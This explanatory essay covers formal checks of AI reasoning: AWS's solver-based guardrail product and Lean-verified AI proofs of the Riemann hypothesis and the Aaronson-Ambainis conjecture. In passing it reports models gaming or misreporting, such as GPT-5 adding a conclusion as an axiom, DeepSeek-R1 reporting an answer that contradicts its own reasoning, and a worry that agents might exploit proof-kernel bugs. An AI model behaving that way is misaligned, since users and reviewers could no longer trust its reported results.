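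1. The company uploads a document, such as a staff handbook. Language models extract rules and variables from it, and the company reviews and tests them.
2. When the assistant answers a question, several language models separately translate the question and the answer into values for those variables.
3. A solver checks whether the translated answer is consistent with the rules.

One of AWS's examples is a rule about parental leave:

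full-time ∧ more than 12 months' service → eligible for parental leave

The solver can return several results. The first row below is AWS's own example, and the others follow from the same rule:

| Employee | Assistant's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months' service | Eligible | Valid |
| Full-time, 18 months' service | Not eligible | Invalid |
| Full-time, length of service unknown | Eligible | Satisfiable (it may be true or false) |
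| Part-time, 18 months' service | Not eligible | Satisfiable |

The last row may be surprising because the formula does not rule out leave for part-time staff. It states that full-time staff with a year's service qualify, but not that only they do. If the company wants to exclude everyone else, as the handbook probably implies, somebody has to add that condition to the formula.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the rules, but the technical documentation describes the solver's step as sound if the translation is correct and warns that the translation may contain errors. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025), by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues at AWS, reports soundness above 99% for a method that checks repeated translations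 against one another. That is a very good result, but it is a measured success rate for the whole process, not a mathematical guarantee.

The product gives each translation a confidence score equal to the share of models that produced an equivalent version. If three out of four agree, the score is 0.75. The company sets a threshold, and the product flags any translation below it as ambiguous and shows the competing readings. The score measures agreement, not accuracy, so a misreading that all the models share would receive 1.0.

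The accuracy of the translation depends heavily on how the company describes its variables. In AWS's example, an employee mentions having worked there for two years. If the variable is described only as "how long the employee has worked", the models may not convert this to 24 months. A better description specifies complete months and tells the models to convert years. The documentation also warns against entering "eligible for parental leave" as a rule with no conditions, because the solver would then treat everyone as eligible. This is the same fault as GPT-5's most common addition, but here it would be in the company's permanent rules and affect every answer.

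The product generates a report to help people review the rules. The report links each rule and variable to its source sentences and scores how completely and accurately the rules represent the document. AWS intends the report for subject experts who do not know formal logic.

A "valid" result covers only what the variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims they can submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether the note is fake, the product may call the claim valid. It will probably list "fake doctor's note" among the parts it could not translate, so a company that displays only the word "valid" would discard that warning. The product only reports its findings, and the company's own software decides whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user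 for more information.

### The five questions applied to formalization

1. *Do the symbols mean what their names suggest?* The solver ignores the names, so changing "Allergic" to "P7" throughout would not affect the verdict. A reader can therefore see more in a name than the formula contains. In an example from Olausson and colleagues, GPT-4 recorded that Heinrich Schmidt was a Nazi German politician with a single symbol, NaziGermanPolitician. Prover9 then could not conclude that he was German, because no formula connected that symbol with "German".

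2. *Does the answer depend on them?* The solver's verdict does, by construction. The user's answer may not, if the system falls back on the model's own reasoning or the program merely prints what the model had decided. In Amazon's product, the assistant has already written its answer before the solver runs, and the formulas affect the user only if the company's software acts on the result.

3. *Do they record everything that mattered?* The formulas contain every premise the solver used, including added ones, which is a clear advantage over free text. They do not show where a premise came from. To decide whether a pear would sink in water, Lyu and colleagues' system wrote down the densities of both from the model's memory, and the program treated them as facts. In another case it correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's conquests, but its reasoning included the claim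 that Pakistan contains Afghanistan and India. The error was at least in the record, where a reader could find it.

4. *Can a person read them and act on them?* Corrections take effect reliably: if the doctor replaces "not allergic" with "allergic" and runs the solver again, the proof of amoxicillin fails. Few doctors can read the notation, however. Lyu and colleagues put English comments beside the code for this reason, but in their main experiments nothing forced the comments and the code to agree. A user might approve a comment while the interpreter ran something different.

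5. *Does the answer the user receives follow from them?* It does if software prints the verdict. If a model writes the answer, the two can differ in either direction. GPT-5 reported "uncertain" after a successful proof about the Olympics. In the problem about Max's design, DeepSeek-R1 concluded in its reasoning that the answer was uncertain and then reported "true", when the correct answer was "false".

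## Machine-checked proofs: the Riemann hypothesis

A solver's proof is only as reliable as the translation into formal language it starts from, and everyday English is hard to translate. Mathematical statements are already close to exact, and experts can agree on a formal version years before anyone has a proof. Mathematics is therefore the strongest case for symbolic steps. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is the best example.

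On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. It had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, written in Lean, the proof language Kim and colleagues used in their experiments. No paper explained the argument. The Lean community certified the proof as correct the next day, although nobody could have read more than a small part of it.

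### How Lean checks a proof

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes formal proof as exhaustive checking down to the basic rules of logic, which in practice takes a computer. Lean treats a statement as a type, or category, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. Suppose *p* is a proof of *P*, and *h* is a proof of "if *P*, then *Q*". Then *h* works as a function that turns a proof of *P* into a proof of *Q*:

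*p* : *P*

*h* : *P* → *Q*

*h p* : *Q*

Lean accepts the last line only after checking that *h* needs a proof of *P* and that *p* is one. A long proof contains an enormous number of such steps.

A small program called the kernel makes these checks. Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that every proof has to pass the kernel, whoever or whatever wrote it. A reader therefore needs to trust the kernel, the axioms, the definitions and the theorem's statement, but not Claude.

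Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. If Claude had added the conclusion as an axiom, as GPT-5 did with the Tokyo medals, it would have appeared alongside those three.

Lean's logic is also closely related to standard set theory. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) add to set theory the assumption that infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" (extremely large infinite sizes) exist. They prove that this extended theory and Lean's logic have exactly the same theorems within a broad class of statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

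### What the theorem's statement says

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(*s*), where *s* is a complex number with a real and an imaginary part. When the real part is greater than 1, the function is an infinite sum:

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2*ˢ* + 1/3*ˢ* + 1/4*ˢ* + …

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function from its original domain to every other complex number except 1. The points where it equals zero determine how closely the primes follow their expected distribution. It has "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½.

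Lean's shared mathematical library, Mathlib, states this in one line of code, which the table below takes piece by piece. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines the line by removing conditions and proving in Lean what changes. The last column includes its results for the two exceptions:

| Part of the line | Meaning | If someone removed it |
|---|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number *s* | There would be no *s* to discuss |
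| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if ζ(*s*) is zero | The statement would be false, for example at *s* = 3 |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and *s* is not −2, −4, −6 … | The statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0 |
| `s ≠ 1` | and *s* is not 1 | Nothing would change |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of *s* is ½ | There would be no claim |

The condition `s ≠ 1` excludes a point where ζ has no value in ordinary mathematics. Every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to make ζ(1) about −0.977. David Loeffler, who wrote *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) with Michael Stoll, first announced the formal statement without this condition, and the mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If Mathlib's value had been 0, the formal hypothesis without the condition would have been false for a reason unrelated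 to prime numbers.

Buzzard gives a simpler example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. If someone forgets "positive" when writing the theorem in Lean, the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

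That mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the result. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. If the Riemann line had covered only real numbers, it would have been true and fairly easy to prove, but it would not have applied to the zeros that matter. The kernel would have accepted the proof, and only a person reading the statement could have noticed the mistake.

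### Why library definitions are easier to audit

The line is short because `riemannZeta` refers to a definition elsewhere in Mathlib, so an auditor has to trust that definition too, and there are good reasons to. Loeffler and Stoll's project used it to develop the theory of zeta and related functions, including a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. A wrong definition would probably have made some known result impossible to prove. According to Hales, Mathlib has more than 700 contributors and nearly 300,000 theorems, which means many people have had a chance to notice mistakes.

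The definition also existed before the proof, so Claude could not adjust it to make the theorem easier to prove. DeepSeek-R1's faulty translation in the Tokyo example was used for only one question, so nobody had an earlier chance to find the fault.

Some mathematical statements are much harder to audit. The Xena post mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom proved a formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. That statement relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the library's definitions of the exceptional groups carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's system had proved it, presumably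 because a mistake in the list of groups would usually make the theorem false.

Someone also has to check that a Lean file contains the advertised theorem. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 mathematical results in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper announced a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proved only a corollary.

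### What the community and Rubinstein checked

Buzzard's post proposed four tests for AI-generated proofs, eight days before Alpöge's release. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applied all four:

1. **The statement is right.** Alpöge had proved Mathlib's own version, which experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
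3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's official kernel and several other checkers accepted the exported proof. The export was inert data, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. Rubinstein's team compiled all 175,187 files, listed the axioms and ran every file through Lean's kernel again. An independently written kernel, nanoda, then checked the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, theorems and so on) that the results depend on. None of these checks found an error. They covered the Riemann hypothesis and four related theorems, including a generalized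 hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a wider family of similar functions.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein's team also checked this version, and six kernels accepted it. The two versions state the five theorems in identical words but use different releases of Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland reports that Sutherland found differences in some of the underlying definitions and had not formally checked that the two versions were equivalent. Neither proof depends on the other, so this affects the comparison more than the result.

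The volunteers used several kernels because any one of them might have a bug. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that AI agents had become very effective at finding faults in software, including Lean's kernel. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a fault instead of proving what it was asked to prove. Breitner had never seen an agent try this without being told to.

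One of the checkers, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a proof of a false statement. Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's supervision. The assurance is slightly circular because the official kernel checked con-leche's proof. A compiler fault could also still cause errors, but a second version, con-ron, reduces this risk because it is written in another programming language. The Riemann proof could be wrong only if independently written checkers all failed on the same 17 million lines, which is extremely unlikely.

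### Knowing that it is true and understanding why

The certificate establishes that the Riemann hypothesis is true, so mathematicians can use the result, but it does not explain why the zeros lie where they do. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge chose not to publish written versions of more than 250,000 pages. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected extracting the ideas to take years.

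Mathematicians already understand the outline. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) describes one hard estimate and two familiar transformations:

1. The hard part proves an upper limit on certain sums over primes, within carefully chosen ranges.
2. A zero with a real part greater than ½ would push those sums past the limit, so no such zero exists.
3. A symmetry of the zeta function reflects each nontrivial zero across the line at ½. A zero to the left of the line would therefore have a partner to the right, which step 2 rules out.

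Most of what people still have to understand is in step 1. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with help from AI models. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms but does not yet prove any of them outright. Lean has verified that the inequality holds, but the guide is still some way from explaining why.

A readable paper accompanying a Lean proof would not necessarily explain that proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written one. The theorem still holds if the Lean statement states it correctly. But readers cannot assume that Lean checked the written argument, which may be plausible without matching the formal proof.

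Alpöge has described the strategy he suggested and the points where Claude went beyond what he knew, but the Lean files contain only the finished proof. They do not record abandoned attempts or why Claude tried one construction before another. A mathematician who understood every line would still not know what computation inside the network had produced it. Nobody needs to know this to trust the theorem, but it would matter to someone trying to predict how the model will behave on another task.

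### The Aaronson-Ambainis proof

Another AI proof from the same month shows what human understanding adds. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits (0 or 1) and whose values lie between 0 and 1. The "influence" of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

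*f*(*x*) = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

Flipping *x*₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of *x*₃ is only 0.01. Flipping *x*₁ changes the value by 0.2, but only when *x*₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.04 × ½ = 0.02. By the same reasoning, the influence of *x*₂ is also 0.02.

The conjecture states that if such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit must have substantial influence, however many bits there are. The guaranteed influence depends on how much the value varies and on the polynomial's degree, which is the largest number of bits multiplied together in one term.

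This matters for quantum computing because the chance that a quantum computer answers "yes" is a polynomial of this kind. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, fix its value, and repeat until the polynomial is nearly constant. That constant is roughly the chance of a "yes". So on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer readings of the data than an ordinary computer.

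The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run with a non-public Anthropic model, and Lean accepted it. Four specialists, Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, then read the proof and wrote an exposition. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) gives both the Lean certificate and the specialists' reading as reasons to believe the proof, although he had not yet understood it himself.

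| | Riemann hypothesis | Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Is the result true? | Yes, Lean accepted the proof | Yes, Lean accepted the proof |
| Do people understand the proof? | In outline, with the hardest part still to explain | Yes, specialists have read and explained it |
| Do people know how the model found it? | Only partly, from Alpöge's account | No, and Aaronson did not know how much PSI's own system had contributed |

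The specialists can now judge which ideas are new and where else they might work. PSI named earlier work that the proof builds on, and the four readers recognised how the proof extended several lines of research. This taught them about the argument but not about how the model searched for it.

### Which other tasks have exact statements?

Software is the most promising case outside mathematics. *Theorem Proving in Lean*, an introduction to the language, explains that people can also prove that hardware, programs and network protocols meet their specifications. Con-leche is an example, because its specification, "never accepts a proof of a false statement", has an exact mathematical meaning.

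For most practical tasks, only part of the problem is as exact as this:

| Task | What someone could prove | What the proof would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Checking Lean proofs | The checker never accepts a false theorem | Whether the compiler and hardware work correctly |
| Controlling a drug pump | The software never exceeds the set maximum dose | Whether the maximum suits the patient |
| Applying a leave policy | An employee with certain recorded facts qualifies | Whether the facts are right and the rules express the policy |
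| Treating pneumonia | The recommendation follows from the guideline | Whether the patient has pneumonia and the guideline fits the case |

A hospital could improve the last two kinds of task by settling its definitions in advance and reusing them, as Mathlib does. People would then have more chances to notice mistakes. But no library can define "consolidation" so exactly that a kernel could confirm it from an X-ray, and "the right treatment" also depends on evidence and on what the patient wants.

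### The five questions applied to machine-checked proofs

1. *Do the symbols mean what their names suggest?* In the Riemann statement they do, apart from harmless conventions such as the value at 1. The names inside the proof have no effect on whether it is valid, though misleading ones would make it harder to understand.

2. *Does the answer depend on them?* The certificate does, by construction. If someone deleted a step that the theorem needs, the kernel would reject the proof. Whether Claude's confidence in the theorem depended on the same steps is irrelevant to the certificate.

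3. *Do they record everything that mattered?* They record everything that matters to the truth of the theorem, including every axiom. They omit almost everything about the discovery.

4. *Can a person read them and act on them?* A person can read the twenty or so lines that state the theorems, but not 17 million lines of proof. They can repeat the checks, given a large enough computer. Sutherland recommends about 100 GB of memory for the full comparison, though con-leche alone took under four minutes on a machine with 64 threads and needed about half that memory. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a bigger one.

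5. *Does the answer the user receives follow from them?* The formal theorem does, but a description of it may not. After PSI's announcement, Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, told 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist. It has no effect on the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers, for example. Lean had checked the theorem but not the sentence that most people read.
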